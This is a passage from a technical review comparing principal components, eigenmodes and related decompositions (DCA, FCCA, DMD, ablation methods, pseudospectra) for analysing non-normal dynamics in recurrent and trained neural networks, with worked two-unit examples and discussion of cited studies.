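The methods above require $A$ or a model fitted to recordings. *Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis* (2019) introduced *dynamical components analysis* (DCA), which works directly on recordings, as PCA does. Unlike PCA, DCA takes time into account by looking for the projection of the activity whose past gives the most information about its future.

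Take two consecutive windows of $T$ steps each. The *predictive information* is the mutual information between them, that is, the amount by which knowing the first window reduces uncertainty about the second. For Gaussian activity it depends only on covariances:

$$I_T = \ln|\Sigma_T| - \tfrac12\ln|\Sigma_{2T}|,$$

where $|\Sigma_T|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix of a window of length $T$, with every unit at every time step as a separate variable. A computer adjusts the projection until $I_T$ is as large as possible. Noise that is independent from step to step has no predictive information, however large its variance, so DCA ignores noise that PCA would put first. In one test, the paper hid a three-dimensional chaotic system in 30 dimensions and added noise that was stronger in some directions than in others. When the noise was strong, PCA mostly found noise, while DCA still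 recovered the chaotic trajectory.

We can find the best single direction for the two-unit example by hand if $T = 1$. The predictive information is then

$$I_1 = -\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the projected activity at one step and at the next. DCA therefore selects the direction with the strongest one-step correlation. (In this special case, if the correlations are positive, it agrees with an older method called slow feature analysis.) In the symmetric network this is the slow eigenmode, which is also the first PC. In the two-unit example it is proportional to $(1, 1.08)$, which is 45 degrees from the first PC. Including unit 2 helps because unit 2's present activity predicts unit 1's next value.

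The gain is modest, with the correlation rising from 0.962 for the first PC to 0.970, and the predictive information from 1.29 to 1.42 nats, out of 2.30 for the whole state. Although the two directions are 45 degrees apart, their projections are nearly the same signal, with a correlation of 0.992, because unit 2's activity is much smaller than unit 1's.

Kumar and colleagues measured such angles for a related method, *feedback controllability components analysis* (FCCA), which finds the subspace through which a feedback controller could most easily regulate the network. A controller has to estimate the state from past readouts and then correct it. FCCA minimises the trace of $PQ$, where $Q$ is the covariance of the estimation error and $P$ is the matrix that gives the cost of correcting each starting state. It estimates this trace from the same kind of time-lagged covariances that DCA uses.

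Kumar and colleagues proved that FCCA and PCA have the same candidate solutions when $A$ is symmetric with distinct eigenvalues and every unit receives equal independent noise. In that case both methods find the slowest eigenmodes. They used simulations for non-normal networks because they could not solve for the best FCCA subspace. In networks of 100 excitatory and 100 inhibitory units, the angle between the two-dimensional FCCA and PCA subspaces increased almost steadily as the networks were made more non-normal. The abstract describes this link between non-normality and divergence as proven, but the proof covers only symmetric networks, which are not the only normal ones. The paper treats every real normal matrix as either symmetric or orthogonal, but a matrix that both rotates and shrinks activity can be normal without being either.

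They then applied both methods to recordings, and the subspaces were 49 to 68 degrees apart on average in three datasets from the motor and sensory cortex of monkeys, and more than 67 degrees apart in the hippocampus of a rat. The angles alone are weak evidence of an important difference, for the reason given above, but linear decoders also predicted the animals' behaviour better from the FCCA subspace than from the PCA subspace in every dataset, so the two subspaces contained usefully different signals. The recordings don't establish that non-normality caused the difference.

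DCA finds a subspace without ordering the directions inside it, so it has no "first dynamical component" to compare with the first PC unless the user asks for a single dimension. It assumes that the statistics of the activity don't change over time, and the user has to choose $T$. It also uses the same directions for past and future, although in a non-normal network the activity that best predicts the future may not be the most predictable. In the two-unit example, unit 2 helps to predict unit 1, but not the reverse. Canonical correlation analysis can separate predictive activity from predictable activity because it allows different directions for past and future.

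### Removing a unit, a component or a mode

Interpretability researchers often test a part of a network by removing it (*ablation*). In a non-normal network, the result depends on how they define removal.

In the noise-driven two-unit example, holding unit 2 at zero reduces the variance of unit 1 from 79.3 to 5.3, although unit 2 carries only 1.7% of the total variance. Total variance falls by 75.3, of which only 1.3 is unit 2's own. The entry for unit 2 in the first observability Gramian above is also 75.3, because holding unit 2 at zero amounts to removing the noise that enters there.

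To remove a PC with unit-length direction $p$ from a state, subtract its orthogonal projection:

$$x \;\to\; x - p\,(p^\top x).$$

To remove an eigenmode, subtract the pattern $r_a$ in the amount that its left eigenvector reads out:

$$x \;\to\; x - r_a\,(\ell_a^\top x).$$

The second operation is an *oblique* projection, because it moves the state along $r_a$ until $\ell_a^\top x = 0$, and $r_a$ is not perpendicular to the set of states that satisfy this condition. Unlike an orthogonal projection, it can lengthen the state, by a factor of up to the projection's norm, $\|r_a\|\,\|\ell_a\|$, which is 5.1 for both modes of the two-unit example.

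In the state $(0,1)$, unit 1 is inactive, but the state contains 5 units of the slow mode. Removing that mode gives $(-5,1)$, which makes unit 1 strongly active and the state about five times as long. The removal still has the intended effect on the dynamics, because the remaining state is pure fast mode. It halves at every step, and the slow mode does not return unless new input excites it.

Removing the first PC from $(0,1)$, by contrast, hardly changes the state, because the state contains very little of that PC. Three steps later, unit 1 still reaches 2.99, compared with 3.02 without the ablation, because the second PC has driven the first one up again. A single orthogonal ablation therefore removes a component from the current state but does not prevent it from returning in later states.

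We can also repeat each removal at every step while noise keeps arriving:

| Held at zero | Total variance that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.6 |
| Unit 2 | 5.3 |
| First PC | 1.2 |
| Second PC | 13.3 |
| Slow eigenmode | 34.7 |
| Fast eigenmode | 136.8 |

Removing the fast mode increases the variance by 70%, because it also removes the cancellation between the two nearly parallel modes. The increase doesn't imply that the fast mode's function is to suppress activity.

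The second PC is less than 2 degrees from unit 2's axis, but holding it at zero leaves 2.5 times as much variance as holding unit 2 at zero. This is because the first PC remains free and includes enough of unit 2 to keep driving unit 1. Holding the second PC at zero gives the network an actual time constant of 25.6 steps. The same figure was an artefact when it came from regressing the first PC on its own past.

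The choice of operation depends on the claim being tested. Removing a mode suits claims about what that mode contributes to later activity, because the other modes continue exactly as before. An orthogonal projection is a smaller intervention and suits claims about what a downstream readout extracts from the current state. In a nonlinear network, an oblique projection with a large norm may push the state well outside the region where the linear approximation holds, so that the result reflects behaviour the network never normally shows.

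### Matching questions to decompositions

The last column of the table gives the leading direction, as an angle from unit 1's axis, for the two-unit example with both units driven and read out.

| Question | Decomposition | What it requires | Two-unit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patterns evolve independently, and how fast do they decay? | Eigenmodes | $A$ | 0° (slow mode) |
| Which orthogonal patterns drive which? | Schur decomposition | $A$ and an ordering | 0°, driven by 90° |
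| Which few directions hold most of the variance? | PCs | Recordings, or $A$ and the noise | 1.8° |
| Which states can inputs reach most cheaply? | Controllability Gramian | $A$ and $B$ | 1.8° |
| Which single push is largest after $k$ steps? | Singular vectors of $A^k$ | $A$, $k$ and a norm | 76° for $k=3$ |
| Which steady noise produces the most variance? | Stochastic optimals | $A$ and a norm | 77° |
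| Which states most affect the output? | Observability Gramian | $A$ and $C$ | 77° |
| What is a small model with nearly the same response to inputs? | Balanced truncation | $A$, $B$ and $C$ | Pattern at 4.6°, readout at 74° |
| Which directions best predict their own future? | DCA | Recordings in time order, and $T$ | 47° for $T=1$ |

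## What depends on coordinates and on the data

Every decomposition in the table above assumes a choice of coordinates, meaning what to record and on what scale, and many must be estimated from a finite recording, so the results don't always describe the network alone. PCs depend heavily on the coordinates, while eigenmodes do not. However, small errors in the matrix can change the eigenmodes a lot, and the usual method of fitting them to data starts with PCA, so it has some of the same problems.

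### Rescaling one unit

Suppose that someone measures unit 2 of the two-unit example on a finer scale, so that all its values are ten times larger. The matrix entry for the connection from unit 2 to unit 1 then changes from 2 to 0.2, although the network itself is the same.

In general, any invertible matrix $T$ defines new coordinates $x' = Tx$, in which

$$A' = TAT^{-1}, \qquad Q' = TQT^\top, \qquad \Sigma' = T\Sigma T^\top.$$

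If $Ar = \lambda r$, then $A'(Tr) = TAr = \lambda\,(Tr)$. The eigenvalue does not change, and the new eigenvector $Tr$ describes the same network state as $r$ in the new coordinates. The left eigenvector becomes $(T^{-1})^\top\ell$, so the amount of the mode, $\ell^\top x$, does not change either.

Changing coordinates by $T$ multiplies the covariance on the right by $T^\top$, but the dynamics by $T^{-1}$. These are equal only if $T$ is a rotation or reflection. For any other $T$ (apart from an overall change of scale), the new PCs are generally different patterns, not the old ones expressed in new coordinates. After unit 2 is rescaled, the first PC is 69 degrees from unit 1's axis and carries 67% of the variance. Translated back into the original coordinates, it is 14.6 degrees from that axis, compared with 1.8 degrees before the rescaling. The slow eigenmode is still unit 1 alone.

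Researchers often try to avoid an arbitrary scale by dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation before PCA. With two correlated units, this always makes the PCs the sum and the difference of the scaled activities, whatever the network does. In the two-unit example, the first PC then has 62% of the variance.

### Modal and whitened coordinates

If a matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, we can choose $T = L$, the matrix of left eigenvectors, so that the coordinates are the mode amounts. The dynamics become the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, which is normal, and no state of the two-unit network grows in these coordinates. (A complex pair becomes a block that rotates and scales, which is also normal.) But each mode now receives kicks of variance 26, and the kicks to the two modes have a correlation of $-0.98$, so the large variances that came from non-normal dynamics now come from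 large, correlated noise. The first PC in these coordinates is 21 degrees from the slow mode's axis, so making the dynamics normal hasn't aligned the PCs with the eigenmodes.

*Whitening* goes to the other extreme. It rotates the axes onto the PCs and divides each by its standard deviation, so that $\Sigma' = I$. Every direction then has variance 1. Any set of perpendicular axes is as good as any other, and there are no longer any particular PCs to find. The Lyapunov equation becomes

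$$A'A'^\top = I - Q',$$

so no singular value of $A'$ can exceed 1, and transient growth is impossible in whitened coordinates. In the two-unit example, the largest one-step gain falls from 2.24 to 0.994. The eigenvectors are still only 48 degrees apart, so the matrix remains non-normal, though much less so.

Whether a matrix is normal therefore depends on the *inner product*, the rule that assigns lengths and angles to states. Weiss (2003), in *Coordinate invariance in stochastic dynamical systems*, shows that changing coordinates from $x$ to $Tx$ is equivalent to keeping $x$ and measuring its squared length as $x^\top M x$, with $M = T^\top T$. The condition numbers that Dhor and Chen report for language models are also for matrices fitted in particular coordinates, and would change if those coordinates were rescaled.

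### What could fix an inner product

The most common choice is the ordinary dot product between the units' activities. This makes sense if the units are physically real, as neurons are, or if a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, because rotating the axes would then change the form of the network. Even then, the scale of each unit isn't always fixed. A rectifier, which passes positive values and blocks negative ones, works the same way at any scale, so multiplying a unit's activity by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. In a purely linear network, nothing in the dynamics singles out the units.

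The noise is a better candidate for questions about variance. If it reaches every direction, one can choose coordinates in which it has equal strength everywhere, which amounts to measuring squared length as $x^\top Q^{-1}x$. Amplification then has a meaning that doesn't depend on the original coordinates. Weiss defines the gain of a noisy system by comparing the activity covariance with the noise covariance. The discrete-time equivalent is

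$$g = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma Q^{-1}),$$

and $T$ cancels out of it. For the two-unit example $g = 80.6$, even in modal coordinates, where the matrix is normal. The smallest gain possible with the same eigenvalues is the sum of $1/(1-|\lambda|^2)$ over the modes, which is 6.6.

Weiss concludes that non-normality is a symptom that depends on the coordinates, and that the underlying property is a violation of *detailed balance*. A system in detailed balance passes between any two states equally often in both directions, so a recording of it has the same statistics when played backwards. The two-unit network violates detailed balance because unit 2's present activity has a covariance of 4.85 with unit 1's next value, while the covariance between unit 1's present activity and unit 2's next value is only 1.21. Playing the recording backwards would swap these numbers. This imbalance produces a steady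 circulation of the state around its average in any choice of coordinates.

To separate the effects of non-normality from those of violating detailed balance, Weiss studied non-normal dynamics with an adjustable angle between the modes. With equal independent noise, the gain rose steeply as the modes became parallel. With noise chosen to restore detailed balance, the gain stayed at its minimum for every angle. This is convincing evidence that the matrix alone doesn't determine amplification. The relevant criterion for whether PCs match eigenmodes is whether the matrix is normal in the coordinates that equalise the noise, which is not quite the same as detailed balance. For example, a decaying rotation under equal noise violates detailed balance because it always turns the same way, but its matrix is normal and PCA finds its plane correctly.

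Many trained networks, however, have no internal noise. Their activity varies because their inputs vary, so $Q$ depends on the dataset, and an inner product based on $Q$ describes the network together with that dataset. If the inputs enter along only a few directions, $Q$ has no inverse and can't define lengths along the other directions.

A downstream readout could define the length of a state $x$ through the observability Gramian, with squared length $x^\top W_o x$ equal to the total output that the state goes on to produce. States that matter equally to the output then have equal length. No state can grow in length over time, because output already produced no longer counts. If only unit 2 is read out, activity in unit 1 has length zero, which is reasonable for explaining that output but useless for explaining unit 1.

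$A$ does not determine any of these choices. Eigenvalues and the lines along which eigenmodes lie depend only on the network's dynamics. Angles between eigenmodes, condition numbers and PCs also depend on the inner product, and PCs depend on the noise or inputs as well. Some other decompositions depend less on the coordinates. The Hankel singular values are the same in all coordinates, provided the inputs and outputs are physically the same, and so is the one-dimensional signal that DCA extracts.

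### Errors in the matrix

Being well defined doesn't make a quantity easy to estimate. Suppose that the true matrix is $A$ but we have $A + E$, because of rounding or a poor fit. The *Bauer–Fike theorem* limits the damage. Every eigenvalue $\mu$ of $A+E$ satisfies

$$\min_a |\mu - \lambda_a| \le \kappa\,\|E\|,$$

where $\|E\|$ is the largest singular value of $E$ and $\kappa$ is the eigenvector condition number. For a normal matrix $\kappa = 1$, and no eigenvalue can move further than the size of the error. For the two-unit example $\kappa = 10.1$, so an error of 0.01 might move an eigenvalue by as much as 0.10, enough to take the slow mode to the edge of instability.

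The actual worst case is milder but still bad. Add a connection of strength $e$ from unit 1 back to unit 2. The eigenvalues become

$$0.7 \pm \sqrt{0.04 + 2e}.$$

With $e = 0.01$, the slow mode of the two-unit example has an eigenvalue of 0.945 and a time constant of 17.7 steps. With $e = -0.01$, its time constant is 5.8 steps. In the symmetric network, the time constant stays between 8.6 and 10.6 steps for an error of the same size. In the two-unit example, the slow mode stops decaying at $e = 0.025$. The two modes merge at $e = -0.02$ and become an oscillation below that value.

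The *pseudospectrum* shows this sensitivity as a region in the complex plane. For a given $\varepsilon$, it contains every number that is an eigenvalue of $A+E$ for some error $E$ with $\|E\| \le \varepsilon$. Equivalently, it contains every $z$ for which the smallest singular value of $zI - A$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The region consists of discs of radius $\varepsilon$ around the eigenvalues if $A$ is normal, and can be much larger if it is not. The two-unit example's pseudospectrum reaches the value 1 at $\varepsilon = 0.024$, while the symmetric network's reaches it at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The eigenvalues of the 100-pattern memory chain are far more sensitive than those of the two-unit example.

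Pseudospectra, unlike eigenvalues, also give a lower limit on transient growth. If an error of size $\varepsilon$ can create an eigenvalue of modulus $\rho > 1$, then some starting state of the original, stable network must grow by a factor of at least $(\rho-1)/\varepsilon$ at some time. In the two-unit example, an error of 0.12 can create an eigenvalue of 1.25, which guarantees growth by a factor of at least about 2.06, and the true maximum is 3.11.

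These results all concern the worst possible error of a given size, and errors from regression are not the worst possible. Suppose that we estimate $A$ from $m$ steps of noise-driven activity by least squares. For a long recording, the standard error of a real eigenvalue is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{(\ell_a^\top Q\,\ell_a)\,(r_a^\top\Sigma^{-1}r_a)}{m}}.$$

With 1,000 steps, this is 0.019 for the slow mode of the two-unit example and 0.014 for that of the symmetric network. The difference is only 35%, although the condition numbers differ by a factor of ten. The network's activity varies most along the slow mode, so the data provide a lot of information about what the network does to that pattern. Unlike the Bauer–Fike bound, the formula also gives the same answer in any coordinates. The bound is more relevant to errors that don't depend on the activity in this way, such as those from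 rounding the weights or linearising a network at slightly the wrong point.

### Sensitivity of principal components

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so errors in it never get amplified in this way. The variance of a PC moves by no more than the size of the error. The direction is less secure. Given $n$ independent Gaussian samples, the estimated first PC typically rotates towards the second by about

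$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\frac{\sqrt{\mu_1\mu_2}}{\mu_1-\mu_2}$$

radians, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their variances. For the two-unit example, 100 samples are enough to bring this below 1 degree. If the variances were 10 and 9 instead, even 10,000 samples would leave an error of about 5 degrees, and with 100 samples the direction would be nearly arbitrary. (Successive states of a network aren't independent, so a recording usually has to be longer than this suggests.)

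When two PCs have similar variances, the plane they span may still be accurate even if the individual axes are not. A researcher who interprets "PC 3" and "PC 4" separately should check that their variances differ by more than the sampling error. Eigenmodes have a similar problem when their eigenvalues are close, and non-normality makes it worse.

### Dynamic mode decomposition

*Dynamic mode decomposition* (DMD) estimates eigenmodes from recordings. It starts by arranging the recorded states in two matrices, with each column of $Y$ one step later than the corresponding column of $X$:

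$$X = [x(1), \dots, x(m-1)], \qquad Y = [x(2), \dots, x(m)].$$

It then computes the least-squares estimate of the matrix that maps $X$ to $Y$, $\hat A = YX^+$, where $X^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $\hat A$ are estimates of the network's.

If the network has more units than the recording has steps, this usually fits the recording perfectly, noise included. The usual remedy is to compute the singular value decomposition $X = USV^\top$ and keep only its $r$ leading terms. If one has subtracted the mean activity, the columns of $U_r$ are simply the first $r$ PCs. The reduced matrix is

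$$\tilde A = U_r^\top\, Y\, V_r\, S_r^{-1},$$

and if $w$ is one of its eigenvectors, the corresponding pattern over the units is $U_rw$.

The same procedure can be applied to nonlinear systems by replacing the state with a list of chosen functions of it. The fit then approximates the *Koopman operator*, a linear operator that describes how functions of the state change over time, even when the state evolves nonlinearly. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) treats DMD as a finite-data approximation of this operator. When the dynamics differ from one step to the next, as they do between the layers of a transformer, each step needs its own matrix.

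### Truncation bias

Keeping only the leading PCs saves data but can bias the eigenvalues, and a longer recording won't correct this. For a linear network under steady noise, the fitted matrix converges to

$$\tilde A = U_r^\top A\,\Sigma\, U_r\,(U_r^\top\Sigma\, U_r)^{-1} = U_r^\top A\, U_r,$$

where the second equality holds because the PCs are eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. With one PC $u$ this is the single number $u^\top Au$, the 0.962 found earlier for the two-unit example.

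If $A$ is normal, $u^\top Au$ is an average of the eigenvalues and can't exceed the largest of them. If $A$ is non-normal, it can, even when $u$ explains a high share of the variance. In the next table, the coupling from unit 2 to unit 1 varies as before, and the slow mode's true time constant is always 9.5 steps.

| Coupling | Variance kept by first PC | Fitted decay factor | Fitted time constant (steps) |
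|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.900 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 84% | 0.918 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 98.4% | 0.962 | 25.6 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 0.966 | 28.5 |

The estimate gets worse as the first PC captures more of the variance. A strong coupling increases both the variance the first PC captures and the influence of the activity it leaves out.

Researchers nevertheless use variance to justify the truncation. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (2023) applied a Koopman fit to transformer training, treating the weights as the state of a dynamical system. Because there were more than 65,000 weights, the paper projected them onto their top 10 PCs and checked this choice by the variance captured. It also included 32 time delays, so that the fit could predict the next state from a series of past states. Delays can help a great deal. If we predict the first PC of the two-unit example from its last two values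 instead of only the last one, the slower fitted eigenvalue is 0.909 and the time constant is 10.5 steps, because the extra value carries information about the hidden unit.

Truncating again after adding the delays can undo this. The leading PC of those two successive values is their sum, which captures 98% of their variance. Regressing this sum on its own past gives a time constant of 37 steps, a worse estimate than using no delays. The training study also used a reduced SVD after adding its delays. Its eigenvalues may still be correct, but the variance captured can't rule out this error.

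More direct checks are to repeat the fit with more PCs and see whether the eigenvalues settle, or to fit over a longer lag. A fit between states $k$ steps apart estimates $A^k$, so the eigenvalues of $A$ are estimated by taking $k$-th roots. For the first PC of the two-unit example, a lag of 5 steps gives a time constant of 12.8 steps, and a lag of 10 gives 11.0. By then the activity from unit 2 has mostly decayed, leaving the slow mode. If a model's time constant shrinks as the lag increases, the model is missing something. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* fitted DMD to neural recordings at a single lag of around 0.23 seconds, or about five time bins. Avoiding the shortest lag is sensible, but one can't tell from a single lag whether the estimate has settled. Long lags lose the fast modes and make the frequencies of fast oscillations ambiguous.

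### Oscillations from smooth data

PCA can also produce oscillations from data that contain none. For example, a random walk is a linear network with $A = I$ that just accumulates noise. All its eigenvalues are 1, so no mode oscillates. Yet Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that if the walk has many more dimensions than steps, its projections onto the PCs trace cosine waves.

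One can see this by looking at the inner products between states at different times. After centring, the table of these inner products has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance between units (up to scale), and its eigenvectors are the time courses of the PCs. In a space of many dimensions, independent kicks are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of the states at times $s$ and $t$ is therefore proportional to the number of kicks they share, which is whichever of $s$ and $t$ is smaller. The table is practically the same for every such walk. For a long walk of $n$ steps, the $k$-th PC's time course and share of the variance are

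$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first PC accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second PC against the first gives a parabola, which a reader could easily mistake for a meaningful trajectory.

Decay towards a resting state doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the activity starts at rest and every direction decays with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the activity behaves like a random walk for about $1/(1-\lambda^2)$ steps, which is 5 steps for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 500 for $\lambda = 0.999$. When decay rates differ, the slowest directions come to dominate the PCs, so the risk is highest for short recordings of networks with many slow directions.

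DMD can turn this artefact into an apparent mode. The top two PCs of a long random walk are $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$, with $\theta$ running from 0 to $\pi$. Fitting a linear model to them gives a pair of complex eigenvalues with modulus very close to 1 and a period about 2.36 ($3\pi/4$) times the length of the recording. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* found a complex pair near the unit circle in transformers with a constrained weight norm, and a pair outside the circle in unconstrained ones. That difference may well be real, but a random walk can also produce a pair near the circle, so such a pair is not enough to establish that training oscillates.

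Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their theory with the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters. Plots of the PCs of its weights against one another during training strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first PC carried more variance, as it would for a walk with a steady drift. Since training reduces errors and a pure random walk would not, the resemblance suggests that plots of this kind contain little information about how training works.

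Smoothness alone can have the same effect. Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, found oscillating PCs in signals that vary smoothly over time or space and in signals that are shifted copies of one another. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*. For shifted copies, if every shift is equally likely, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them. On a closed loop, the eigenvectors of any such covariance matrix are sines and cosines. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) obtained them from 1,000 randomly shifted copies of a random signal. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the corresponding result for lattice systems whose statistics are the same everywhere.

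### Checking an oscillation

The frequencies of the PCs give a first clue to whether an oscillation is genuine. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which studies networks trained on nuclear physics, says that phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each PC, with lower frequencies explaining more variance. It argues that its own PCs are not phantoms because they show other structure, such as a split between even and odd numbers of protons. A genuine oscillation in a normal network typically occupies two PCs with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. Randomly shifted signals also produce such pairs, so finding one doesn't prove that the oscillation is genuine.

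Changing the length of the recording is a stronger test of whether an oscillation comes from the network's dynamics. The $k$-th PC of an $n$-step random walk has a period of $2n/k$ steps, so doubling the length of the recording doubles every period. An oscillation that comes from the dynamics keeps the same period.

One can also run the same analysis on artificial data that contain only the suspected cause, such as random walks of the same length. Randomising the phases of real recordings gives artificial data with the same smoothness. *A statistically robust framework for detecting and classifying hysteresis patterns* (2026) does this in astrophysics to test whether two measured quantities trace a loop together. It takes the Fourier transform of each series, keeps the amplitudes, draws new random phases and transforms back. Each series keeps its autocorrelation but loses its relationship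 to the other. If PCA finds equally clear curves in these randomised data, coordination between units isn't needed to explain the original curves. But a unit that oscillates keeps its rhythm when its phases are randomised, so this test can't show that an oscillation is absent.

More specialised methods need the same controls. Dyer and Kording point out that jPCA, a technique that looks for rotations in neural activity, can find them where none exist. For a network on a computer, the most direct test is to perturb the state within the plane of the supposed oscillation and check whether the effect rotates at the predicted frequency or stays constant, as it would in a random walk.

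## What the two bases reveal in trained recurrent networks

Many of the problems with fitted matrices disappear when the network runs on a computer, because a researcher can differentiate the update rule to get the exact Jacobian at any state and compute its eigenmodes without recording any activity. Researchers usually read timescales from the eigenmodes and plot the results in the space of the top PCs, assuming that the important modes are visible there. This assumption holds in some trained networks, but in others the top PCs miss nearly everything that the network outputs.

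### Fixed points and their eigenmodes

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced the standard procedure for finding a trained network's fixed points. For a network $dx/dt = F(x)$, they numerically minimise $q(x) = \tfrac12\|F(x)\|^2$, half the squared speed, from many starting states along the network's own trajectories. Because $q = 0$ at every fixed point, stable or not, this method can find *saddles*, which attract activity along most directions and repel it along a few. The most informative fixed points are often saddles, and simulation doesn't find them, because running the network forwards leads to stable points and running it backwards leads to completely unstable ones.

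The search can also stop at a *slow point*, where $q$ is small but not zero. The gradient of $q$ is $J^\top F$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, so the leftover velocity satisfies $J^\top F = 0$. It is a left eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue zero, which in continuous time means a mode that neither grows nor decays. (Sussillo and Barak just call it a zero eigenvector, but in a non-normal network the left and right ones point in different directions.)

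Sussillo and Barak's main example was a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Each input occasionally sends a pulse of $+1$ or $-1$, and the matching output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse. They found 26 fixed points, of which eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, and most of the others were saddles with one unstable eigenmode. When they increased the strength of a pulse from 0 to 1, the trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle and finally crossed to a different memory. The first three PCs displayed the eight memories well, but the pulses lay in other dimensions, so they had to plot the third PC against the input direction to show a switch between memories.

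A second network produced sine waves at any of 51 frequencies, depending on a constant input. For each input, the network had one fixed point, in the middle of the cycle, with a single unstable pair of eigenmodes. That pair's frequency closely matched the output frequency, even though the trajectory stayed far from the fixed point. The 2026 study of rhythm switching used the same method and found similar agreement.

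### The sentiment line attractor

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this procedure on their sentiment classifiers. If we keep only the slowest eigenmode, a word with input vector $u$ that arrives $k$ steps before the end of the review contributes

$$\lambda_1^k\,(\ell_1^\top J_{\text{in}}\,u)\;r_1$$

to the final state, where $J_{\text{in}}$ is the derivative of the update with respect to the input. Since $\lambda_1$ is very close to 1, it hardly matters when the word arrived.

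The factor $\ell_1^\top J_{\text{in}}u$, which is how far a word moves the state along $r_1$, was large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and near zero for neutral ones. This held across the fixed points, which lay along a curve, with $r_1$ pointing along it. Such a curve is an approximate line attractor, and the network uses it mostly to count positive and negative words. A word like "delicious" pushes the state some distance along the curve, and the state stays there until another informative word arrives.

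In the plane of the top two PCs, the network's state drifted towards one end of a cloud for positive reviews and the other end for negative ones, and the fixed points ran through the cloud. A network that forgets quickly could also produce a cloud of this shape if its reviews were consistently positive or negative throughout, so the eigenvalues are needed to show that the state remains in place.

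The slow mode's persistence explains some of its agreement with the PCs. Suppose that every word gave each mode an independent input of variance 1. Over a review of 175 words, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 words would accumulate a variance of 148, and one with a time constant of 100 words would accumulate 49. A factor of three isn't enough to make one direction dominate, so training probably also directs more of the input into the slowest mode.

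The PC plots can mislead, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew $\ell_1$ as an arrow in the PC plane, and a left eigenvector need not lie near that plane. In the two-unit example, $\ell_1$ is 77 degrees from the first PC, so less than a quarter of its length would show on that axis. Their main result doesn't depend on the projection, because they computed $\ell_1^\top J_{\text{in}}u$ in the full space.

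A simple model that only counts words, ignoring their order, reached 93.4% accuracy on Yelp reviews, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from an undiscovered mechanism for phrases like "not bad". On the IMDB film reviews, however, the simple model scored 88.5% and beat all four recurrent architectures, so there may be little to explain beyond word counting. Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed their Jacobians from the complete network, which avoids the false line attractors that Qian and colleagues found in partial recordings. But they didn't remove the slow mode and measure the drop in accuracy, which would have been a more direct test.

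### What different architectures share

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* repeated this kind of analysis on 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, the sine waves, and adding up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other. The networks covered four architectures, two nonlinearities, three sizes, four strengths of regularisation and 30 random seeds.

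The study compared the geometry of pairs of networks by keeping the PCs that hold about 95% of the variance and looking for linear combinations of them that correlate between the two networks. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and by nonlinearity, although they all solved the same task. In one comparison, two trained networks with different nonlinearities were less alike than a trained network and an untrained one. Similar PCs are therefore weak evidence that two networks compute in the same way.

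The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. For the three-bit memory, the study represented each network as a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as edges. All the architectures produced very similar graphs. The method can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so the study excluded those with a different number, which were fewer than 10%. This exaggerates the similarity, but probably only slightly.

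When trained to add up a noisy input, all the architectures formed approximate line attractors. The plain recurrent networks used a single eigenmode with eigenvalue 1, while the gated ones spread the sum over many modes with eigenvalues near 1. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues are very sensitive to small changes in the weights, so it makes little sense to interpret those modes one at a time, and the slow subspace they span is a better unit.

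### When the output avoids the leading PCs

Plotting eigenmodes in PC space is most useful when the network's output comes from the leading PCs. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) found in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* that whether it does depends largely on the size of the output weights before training, which few people would think to report.

The output is a weighted sum of the activity, $z = w^\top x$, which one can write as

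$$z = \rho\,\|w\|\,\|x\|,$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the state. The task fixes the size of $z$. If training includes noise, the activity $\|x\|$ can't be very small, because noise would swamp it. So small output weights require a large $\rho$, and the weights end up along the leading PCs. The authors call these networks *aligned*. Large output weights require a small $\rho$, since otherwise the output would be far too big, and the result is an *oblique* network, whose weights are nearly perpendicular to the leading PCs.

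They trained networks to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise on command. In an aligned network, the top two PCs reproduced the output with an $R^2$ of 0.99. In an oblique network, the top two gave an $R^2$ of only 0.005, and it took eight PCs to exceed 0.9. Yet activity in the two networks was about equally low-dimensional, with four and five PCs, respectively, holding 90% of the variance. In the oblique network, activity in the top two PCs rotated in the *same* direction for both commands, so a researcher who looked only at those PCs would get the computation wrong.

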